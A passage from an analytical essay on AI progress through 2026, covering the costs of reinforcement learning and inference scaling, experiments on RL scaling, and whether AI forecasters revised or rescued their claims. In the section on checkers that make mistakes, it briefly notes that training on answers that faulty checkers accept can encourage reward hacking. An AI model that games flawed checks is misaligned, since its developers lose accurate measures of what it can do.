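No such test is public for any model larger than GPT-4, and open models can't easily provide one. Anyone can measure the loss of a model whose weights are available, and DeepSeek published V4's weights and a technical report in April 2026. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. But DeepSeek also changed how the model handles long texts, among much else, so comparing the two would mix the effects of scale and design. Kan and colleagues also believe that V4 is still much smaller than the leading closed models.

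The companies almost certainly have numbers like these. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before paying for a large run, and Transformer quotes him on the small experiments that come first. If a company published its forecasts, rivals could see how efficient its methods are, and investors could see when a run had fallen short.

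## Did reasoning training and inference scaling take over from pretraining?

Despite problems with the biggest pretraining runs, AI models kept improving at mathematics, science and code after September 2024. Companies were adding computation to RL and to inference, and they usually reported the combined effect as a single score. Judging how long such gains can last requires separating the two effects, because RL uses computation once, during training, while inference uses it every time the model runs.

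### o1, o3 and R1

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning and longer answers together produced the rise from 12% to 74%. The last 19 points came only from using about a thousand times as much inference.

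In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 97% on the same competition and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, where o1 had scored 49%. Its result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and earlier models mostly failed, drew the most attention. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

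The o3 that customers got in April 2025 differed from the one OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI had reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released model. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or a different selection of problems. The December scores are therefore a poor guide to the model people could buy.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was easier to study because DeepSeek published the weights and described the method. The company trained a version called R1-Zero from its base model, V3, by RL alone, without first showing it worked solutions. It rewarded only correct answers and the right format. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its answers grew longer. R1 itself, which also learned from some worked examples, scored about 80%, about the same as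 o1.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) at 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o on the competition, but OpenAI needed a much larger and more expensive base model. A company with a good base model and some spare chips therefore had an obvious reason to try RL first. But a first experiment using about 4% of pretraining compute is weak evidence of what happens when RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

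### Ord's estimate of what RL costs

In an October 2025 essay on this question, Ord began by noting that a reasoning model improves on its base model in two ways. It does somewhat better at any given answer length, and it can make good use of much longer answers. In the case he examined, the gain at a fixed length was modest, and the gain from answers about 30 times longer was much larger.

Ord then compared the two panels of o1's launch chart. Their horizontal axes had no numbers, but he could see that both were logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much RL.

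Ord's 10,000-fold figure assumes the scores follow an S-curve, on which points close to 0% or 100% are harder to gain. A straight line through the same scores would give an increase of about 4,300-fold. Ord found some support for his figure in the o3 launch video, which showed that RL training grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's, while the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%.

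He also noted that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 had received ten times as much RL. On SWE-bench and GPQA, o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, which he took as a sign that GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3. This second comparison can't confirm his rule, because he used the rule to estimate GPT-5's RL compute, which OpenAI has not published.

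To bring in pretraining, Ord used estimates that a thousand times more inference is worth about a hundred times more pretraining, which was the usual step between GPT generations. His figures give the following equivalents. (He did not work out the first two pretraining figures, but they follow from the same exchange rate.)

| Improvement | More inference | More RL | More pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
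| The gain from o3's extra RL over o1 | 3 times | 10 times | about 2 times |
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 20 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

The millionfold figure depends heavily on the exchange rate. With the rates at either end of the range in Ord's earlier work on governance, a GPT generation would take 10,000 or 100 million times as much RL.

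We would expect RL to be less efficient than pretraining because the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every token. Ord estimated that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation in RL as in pretraining.

Companies could ignore the cost of scaling RL while RL was a small part of training. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of training, ten times as much for o3 would still have added only 10%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4, judging by a chart without numbers in its launch video.

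Ord estimated that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, this was worth about one GPT generation. A second millionfold increase on top of Grok 4 would require five new data centres the size of xAI's for every chip xAI already had, and about five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, after which he thought only inference would be left to scale. In January, Amodei had made much the same point about cheap gains, though he expected pretraining to keep growing too.

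One reader objected that xAI's chart had no numbers and that xAI might be worse at RL than OpenAI and DeepMind, which had been doing it for much longer. Another thought the companies might find a far more efficient method and keep it secret. A third replied that somebody might always discover something, but that this was no reason to extend a trend whose cause was running out. That reply seems right as a rule for forecasting, but it also means Ord's conclusion holds only for the methods of 2025.

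The most useful reply came from a reader who accepted Ord's figures. The reader argued that if better algorithms made computation three times more effective each year and better chips added another factor of 1.4, companies would still get ten times as much effective computation every 1.6 years without spending more. Ord largely agreed. He said growing computation would still help, but substantially less than before, and that this lengthened his forecasts "somewhat".

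### Experiments on scaling RL

Ord had to read slopes off marketing charts because companies publish so little. Khatri and colleagues, who did much of their work at Meta, ran controlled experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They took a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and the training program reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured how often the model solved the held-back problems. They fitted the results with this curve:

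$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount *C* of RL computation, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start. *A* is the share the model would reach with unlimited RL. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers compared training methods in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe they called ScaleRL, and tested variations of it in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. They then trained the model for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. With a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

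Marcus had complained that nobody could say what more RL would achieve. Khatri and colleagues could for this one set-up, but only for problems like the ones in training and only for two or three times the computation they had already used. Their experiment was also small by AI companies' standards. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 2,500 times as many chip-hours as their longest run, although Khatri and colleagues used newer chips.

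The curve flattens well below a perfect score; ScaleRL's ceiling was about 61% on the held-back problems. If *B* is 2, about the value found in the 16,000-hour runs, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at ten times. A single run on one set of problems therefore reaches its limit much sooner than Ord's OpenAI charts would suggest. OpenAI presumably kept improving its models by adding new problems and allowing longer answers, but it has not given enough detail to check this.

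Changes to the training setup can raise the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level, which supports Ord's view that longer answers are a large part of what RL makes possible. A larger base model also overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation.

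Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, directly tested how a developer should divide a budget between pretraining and RL. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn the game. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

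Models with lower loss after pretraining scored higher after RL, and models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. At small budgets, putting nearly everything into pretraining worked better. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The researchers saw a similar link between pretraining and later RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

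If this holds for large models, the companies' turn to RL in 2024 was a sensible correction after they had put almost all their computation into pretraining. They would also have reason to build better base models once RL has caught up, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done in 2026. But chess is a narrow subject, and the largest model in the study was tiny compared with commercial ones.

### New abilities or better odds

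Newport compared post-training to tuning a car, and some research supports him. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a prominent view that RL mainly makes a model more likely to do things its base model could already do, but only rarely. The evidence is that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two open models, Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Gemma with 12 billion, with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. RL made the models more consistent and less varied. They solved more problems than the base models at the first attempt, but often fewer when both were allowed 1,024 attempts.

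The result reversed on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded. On BoxNet, a type of puzzle not used in training, RL raised Qwen's first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

They also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model may already have been able to use some of these strategies, since one it uses once in a hundred attempts would probably not appear in 16.

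Shen and colleagues found a similar mixture in chess. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

So the tuning comparison is roughly right about the mechanism but misleading about the effect. If a base model finds the correct answer once in 500 attempts and nobody can tell which attempt it was, the ability is useless. After RL, the model may give that answer most of the time. A user would reasonably call this a new ability, even if the base model could already produce the answer by luck.

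### When the checker makes mistakes

Some people hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by generating answers until a program accepted one of them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on simple programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which first appeared as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task on one benchmark and 50 on another. They accepted any solution that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests to see which were correct.

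Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. More attempts can't fix this, because the ordinary tests would pass the same faulty program every time. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's programs that pass the ordinary tests, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. Several models in the experiment could never have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

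The researchers then gave the models one point for a correct program and a penalty for each faulty program that the checker accepted. More attempts did no harm when there was no penalty, but when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Across their tests, the best number was often below ten.

Results get worse after that because the model finishes the easy tasks early. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is correct 50% of the time and faulty but accepted 1% of the time. On the hard half, an attempt is correct 1% of the time and faulty but accepted 5% of the time. If a correct program scores 1 and an accepted faulty one scores −1, the average score per task is 0.23 after one attempt and peaks at 0.38 after four. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks it will solve,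 and further attempts mostly add faulty programs for the hard ones. After 20 attempts the score is down to 0.24.

The best number of attempts depends on the penalty and the model, so "about ten" is not a general limit. For some model families, such as Code Llama, it was much higher. The researchers also excluded the kind of training behind o1, so the result does not apply to a model that reasons at length and answers once. It also does not apply where the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. In that case, a developer can keep trying for as long as it can afford the computing.

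The same problem can still affect reasoning models through their training. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers often build training sets by keeping the answers a checker accepts. If the checker accepts faulty answers, the developer trains the model on them, which can encourage reward hacking.

### Whether progress slowed

If reasoning had been a poor substitute for pretraining, overall progress would probably have slowed after 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one of the few measures broad enough to test this, because it combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and so allows comparison of models tested on different benchmarks. Since April 2024, the best score has risen by around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126, o1 scored 142 and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167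 in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, which is a rise of about 16 points a year.

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest pretraining effort since GPT-4, set no record on the index, while o1, which is usually thought to use a smaller base model, did. This is good evidence that in late 2024 and early 2025 the largest gains had shifted to reasoning models.

Epoch AI's analysis is weaker evidence about what caused the faster growth. The growth rate changed in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Epoch AI fits one straight line to the scores before the change and another to those after it. If scores jump in September, the two lines can meet some months earlier. But developers were also improving ordinary models that summer with better data and post-training, and nobody can tell from the dates how much each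 contributed. The 2026 figures are even harder to interpret because companies had started to enlarge their base models again.

METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, also point to faster progress. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and lowered its estimate for GPT-4 from about five minutes to three and a half. Under the new estimates, horizons doubled every 4.9 months between the two models' releases, compared with every 6.1 months under the old ones. On the new tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

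In March 2026 METR revised its figures again, correcting an assumption in its model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. METR then ran out of suitable tasks. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizons are therefore fairly strong evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026, but they don't show what has happened since.

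Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons also favour reasoning models, because benchmarks need answers that can be marked reliably and RL works best on the same kind of task. Both would be poor ways to detect a slowdown on work that is hard to mark.

### Cost, reliability and work that is hard to check

Sceptics can accept all these gains and still doubt they are worth the money. One reader of Ord's essay asked whether a translation agency would pay four times as much for a translation with half as many errors when a person would still have to correct it. Ord has also argued that part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from spending more on each task.

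Developers have found ways to limit the computation that reasoning uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes penalising the model for long reasoning during RL. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned under the penalty to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its answers grew longer again. This counts against the idea that better reasoning always means longer answers. But Meta also offers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a question in parallel, which uses more computation without making the user wait longer.

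Reliability remains a problem because METR's main measure allows a model to fail half the time. Ord has suggested that an AI agent is about equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. On that assumption, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success could manage only about five hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%. Real agents may not follow this rule so neatly, but it explains how someone can be impressed by a benchmark and still not trust an agent to work unsupervised. Cheng et al. and Shen et al. both found that RL mostly helps a model get things right the first time, which is encouraging for reliability.

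It is less clear whether the gains spread to other kinds of work. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly with more RL, including on tasks it had not seen in training. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, training two models on the same mathematics problems moved them in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task. The researchers also fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The curves predicted the mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

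For subjects without an answer key, companies can pay experts to provide the judgement. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health. This may well produce a better medical model, but the cost grows with the number of subjects and the hours of expensive expert work, so a developer can't scale it just by adding chips.

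## Did the two camps move the goalposts?

AI kept improving after November 2024, mostly through reasoning training and longer computation at the time of use. The people who had predicted continued improvement were right, but they may still have moved the goalposts. Marcus had accused believers in scaling of replacing a failed claim with a weaker one under the same name, and Chau had accused AI-risk advocates of much the same. Mowshowitz and others thought Sacks and Krishnan had declared a victory they hadn't won. Checking these charges requires comparing what people published before the slowdown reports with what they published afterwards.

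### Revising a belief and rescuing it

Someone moves the goalposts by replacing a failed claim with a different one and presenting the new one as the same. People who admit a mistake and make a new claim are revising a belief, however big the change. It is harder to judge people who keep a central belief and adjust something smaller to fit the news.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely drop a central theory because of one bad result. They usually adjust a supporting assumption, and he thought this was often reasonable. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, but astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin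 found Neptune within a degree of that spot. When Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory either, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein later explained the orbit without it.

Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to save Newton's theory of gravity, but only Neptune led to a new prediction that came true. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its changes keep yielding new predictions and some of them succeed, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures afterward. He thought people could stick with a degenerating theory, because it might recover, but he wanted them to keep an honest public record of its successes and failures.

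The supporting assumption in the scaling debate was that AI would keep improving because developers could add computation outside pretraining. That is like Neptune if believers had pointed to the new route beforehand and could have been wrong about it. It is like Vulcan if they reached for it only after Orion disappointed. Four questions help to tell which:

- Was the earlier claim about pretraining, or about computation in general?
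- Did anyone name the new route before November 2024?
- Did people's confidence or dates change when the evidence did?
- Can the new claim fail?

Only statements made at the time count as evidence, because people tend to remember having been right. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Amodei said in February 2026 that he had believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and length of training. He may well have believed it, but an interview nine years later can't show what he was claiming in 2017. The same rule excludes Chau's recollection that effective altruists told him at conferences in 2022 that scaling would continue indefinitely.

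A remark by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, shows how the rule works. When Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, asked him about o1, he said, "This is something we already knew was possible." The remark does not count, since he made it after the slowdown reports. But he was referring to a July 2023 Epoch AI report on how developers can trade computation in training for computation in use, and that report does count.

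### What believers had published by November 2024

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, before GPT-3. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. He named two such methods, search and learning. One of his examples was the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply, which uses computation when the system runs.

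Anyone who agreed with Sutton in 2019 therefore had no need to change their view in 2024. But Sutton didn't estimate how much ability a given amount of computation would produce, or by when, so his claim was hard to disprove. He is also a poor authority to cite in favor of language models, which he called a dead end in an interview with Patel in September 2025.

Gwern made a riskier claim in his 2020 essay, because a real limit on pretraining would have counted against it. But he also proposed putting a giant pretrained model at the centre of an RL system, four years before companies began to build something similar.

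In an August 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted the pause. He wrote that in 2024 companies would train nothing substantially bigger and would spend their money on fine-tuning and refining the models they had. He put the largest training run at about 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6×10<sup>25</sup>. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch's estimates support the prediction about training runs. When he wrote the post, Kokotajlo expected general AI around 2029, so at least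 one prominent AI-risk advocate had a short timeline that did not depend on uninterrupted growth in pretraining.

The best evidence that advocates had thought about other routes is a December 2023 paper, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Its first author, Tom Davidson, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He and three colleagues studied techniques applied after the main training, such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and picking one. They estimated that for most of the techniques, a developer would need more than five times as much training computation to get the same improvement, and for some, more than 20 times. They warned that this would make AI harder to govern, since many people could improve a model after its release. Ord made a related argument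 about legal thresholds 14 months later.

Davidson and his colleagues relied on other people's published results instead of running experiments, so their multiples are rough. They also didn't foresee that RL on checkable problems would become the main method. But picking the best of many answers is a simple form of inference scaling, and they estimated its value almost a year before Orion's disappointing results.

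Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, and he both feared such systems and wanted the United States to build them before China. He expected progress from more computation, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for removing the obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His main example was letting a model think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. He also warned that companies were running out of internet text and that simply pretraining on more of it could soon run into serious trouble. He guessed that they would get past this "data wall" with RL and synthetic data, but admitted that the shortage of data made his forecast much less certain.

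So five months before the reports, Aschenbrenner had described both the problem and the method that companies would turn to. He also made a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, calling it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. But he expected training runs to keep growing quickly alongside unhobbling, not to be replaced by it. That part of his forecast has gone more slowly, and no public compute figure yet shows a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

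### Where the companies are most open to the charge

Executives have a worse record here than researchers do. In May 2024, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the company's Build conference that AI was nowhere near diminishing marginal returns as computation grew. He compared the supercomputer behind GPT-3 to a shark, the one behind GPT-4 to an orca, and the next one to a whale. Although he spoke of computation in general, the animals stood for training computers, and he named no other route to better models. Taken literally, his claim was already wrong, because scaling laws are power laws, which give diminishing returns at every size. If he meant that the next big training run would improve models as much as the last one had, GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test, and it is evidence against him.

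Six months later, Nadella announced a new scaling law for test-time compute. Marcus's charge fits Microsoft better than it fits any researcher discussed here. An investor who had heard both men could reasonably conclude that the company was using the same word for a different claim.

Anthropic chose its words more carefully. A spokesperson told Booth that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". The following month Jack Clark conceded that larger models were improving less on hard benchmarks. The two statements are compatible, because scaling laws describe loss rather than benchmark scores, but outsiders had no way to check the first one and have only slightly more evidence now. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, and had urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity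 is calculated directly from loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. Outsiders can use such a record to check whether pretraining is still improving, but not whether a particular run met its forecast, unless the company publishes its forecasts too.

Some company claims can be proved wrong because they have dates. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". Redwood does AI safety research and is worried about the technology, but it still thought Anthropic expected AGI too soon.

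Alexandr Wang did not need to change his position. In November 2024 he said that pretraining had hit a wall but AI progress had not. In November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Chau's charge and the text of SB 1047

Chau said SB 1047 rested on a belief in endless returns to scale. The bill did assume that models would keep getting bigger, since few if any were above its threshold in 2024. Booth notes that the threshold in President Biden's executive order was likewise set above every existing model so that it would catch later ones. But a legislator can expect bigger models even if returns diminish, as long as companies are still willing to pay for them. Companies did keep training bigger models, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 both passed 10<sup>26</sup>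 FLOP in the first half of 2025.

The bill's drafters had also considered that training computation might become a bad guide to a model's performance. An early version covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024, even if it had used fewer. Legislators dropped this clause in the summer of 2024. The final version let a state agency change the computation threshold starting in January 2027. Both provisions suggest the drafters were not certain that scaling would keep improving models indefinitely.

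The supporters' best-known statements were about danger. In August 2024 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill a bare minimum for regulating the technology. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", citing biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure as examples. They didn't say whether the danger would come from larger pretraining runs or something else. Chau could fairly have said that their case depended on AI continuing to improve. If progress had stopped in 2024, "soon" would have been wrong, but progress continued.

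Belief in scaling didn't determine who supported the bill either. OpenAI, one of the strongest believers in scaling, opposed it, while Elon Musk, who had predicted AI smarter than any person within about a year, supported it.

So Chau's charge is wrong about the bill and its main supporters. A weaker version is true of people who treated training computation as a lasting measure of danger, but AI-risk advocates such as Ord made some of the sharpest criticisms of that idea. Lovely had also publicly corrected his own earlier predictions.

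Some advocates moved much closer to the sceptics. In early 2025, *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that pretraining would face steep diminishing returns, that RL would not spread usefully beyond tasks with easy checking, and that no known method would lead to general AI. The writer was still sure of the danger, predicting that someone would eventually find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would then die within a year. This position is incompatible with the premise Chau describes.

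*A Bear Case* also said that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of its predictions might be invalid. This condition partly answers a commenter's objection that its tests were so close to general AI that they would give no warning. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, and shortly afterward Mowshowitz treated it as settled. If these results are confirmed, *A Bear Case* has probably failed by its own standard.

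### How Kokotajlo's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most complete record of changing forecasts in this debate. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists dated statements by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, mostly with quotations. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

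| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results of a forecasting model |
| February 2025 | 2028 | | Kokotajlo: a new argument from benchmarks, and the pretraining slowdown |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers |
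| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The April 2026 dates are calculated from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported that the medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

The slowdown affected Kokotajlo's forecast. In February 2025 he said that an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing had convinced him, but that he was probably open to it because "events like the pretraining slowdown" had shaped his intuitions. He had kept his median at 2027 for about two years, so moving it by a year was a modest concession. By the end of 2025 he had moved it much further.

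Reporters made the lengthening look bigger than it was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which retold a story from *The Guardian*, said the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project replied that journalists had compared the year it once thought most likely with a new median, which is a different statistic. Some had also mistaken Lifland's numbers on its website for Kokotajlo's. When the scenario was published, its year was not the median of either man. Measured consistently, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

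By April 2026 both men had shortened their forecasts, because they thought the time horizons measured by METR were doubling faster than they had assumed and because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

They changed their minds far more after METR reported on Anthropic that autumn. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.74). AI reached this speedup five months earlier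 than in *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026 all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

The dates moved both earlier and later as the evidence changed, usually with a stated reason, so this record doesn't fit the charge of goalpost-moving. It also contains successful new predictions of the kind Lakatos asked for. The group judged the early 2026 section of *AI 2027*, headed "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. *AI 2027* had also put Chinese companies about six months behind the leading American one, and the gap is about four months according to one index. Other predictions failed. China had not merged its AI projects, companies were less secure than the scenario said, and answers to a survey question on how much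 the public cared about AI had hardly changed. According to Todd, *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Some of the group's changes deserve more suspicion. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. He had thought such a system would need to complete tasks of about three years with 80% reliability, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he now thought one year would be enough. He announced the change and kept the definition of the milestone, but he did move the goal closer, and his forecast became earlier partly because he had changed a guess that nobody can yet check.

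The automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone than the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, so comparing their dates makes the scenario look more accurate than it is. In August 2026 the group also removed some older predictions from its running score, including those on computation in late 2025, although it had published a separate assessment of its 2025 predictions in February. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but if companies or governments do slow down, nobody will be able to tell whether a missed date was a bad forecast.

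The group's worst miss was in the other direction. In August, Kokotajlo wrote that three methods had given him nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. That confidence was misplaced. Less than three months later, the group found that even their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the pace METR now estimated. If METR is right, Kokotajlo was also wrong to lengthen his timelines during 2025, a shift that began partly with the pretraining slowdown.

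The forecast depends more on this report than on any other evidence, yet METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were going too far too fast, and thought that many of the revisions were "people fixing their failure to update previously". Todd's comparison supports that explanation. In August 2025 Todd had forecast that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of his panel predicted, and the real figure was 94% by September. If anything, these forecasters were too slow to give up a pessimism about AI progress that the slowdown had helped to create.

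### Marcus's wall

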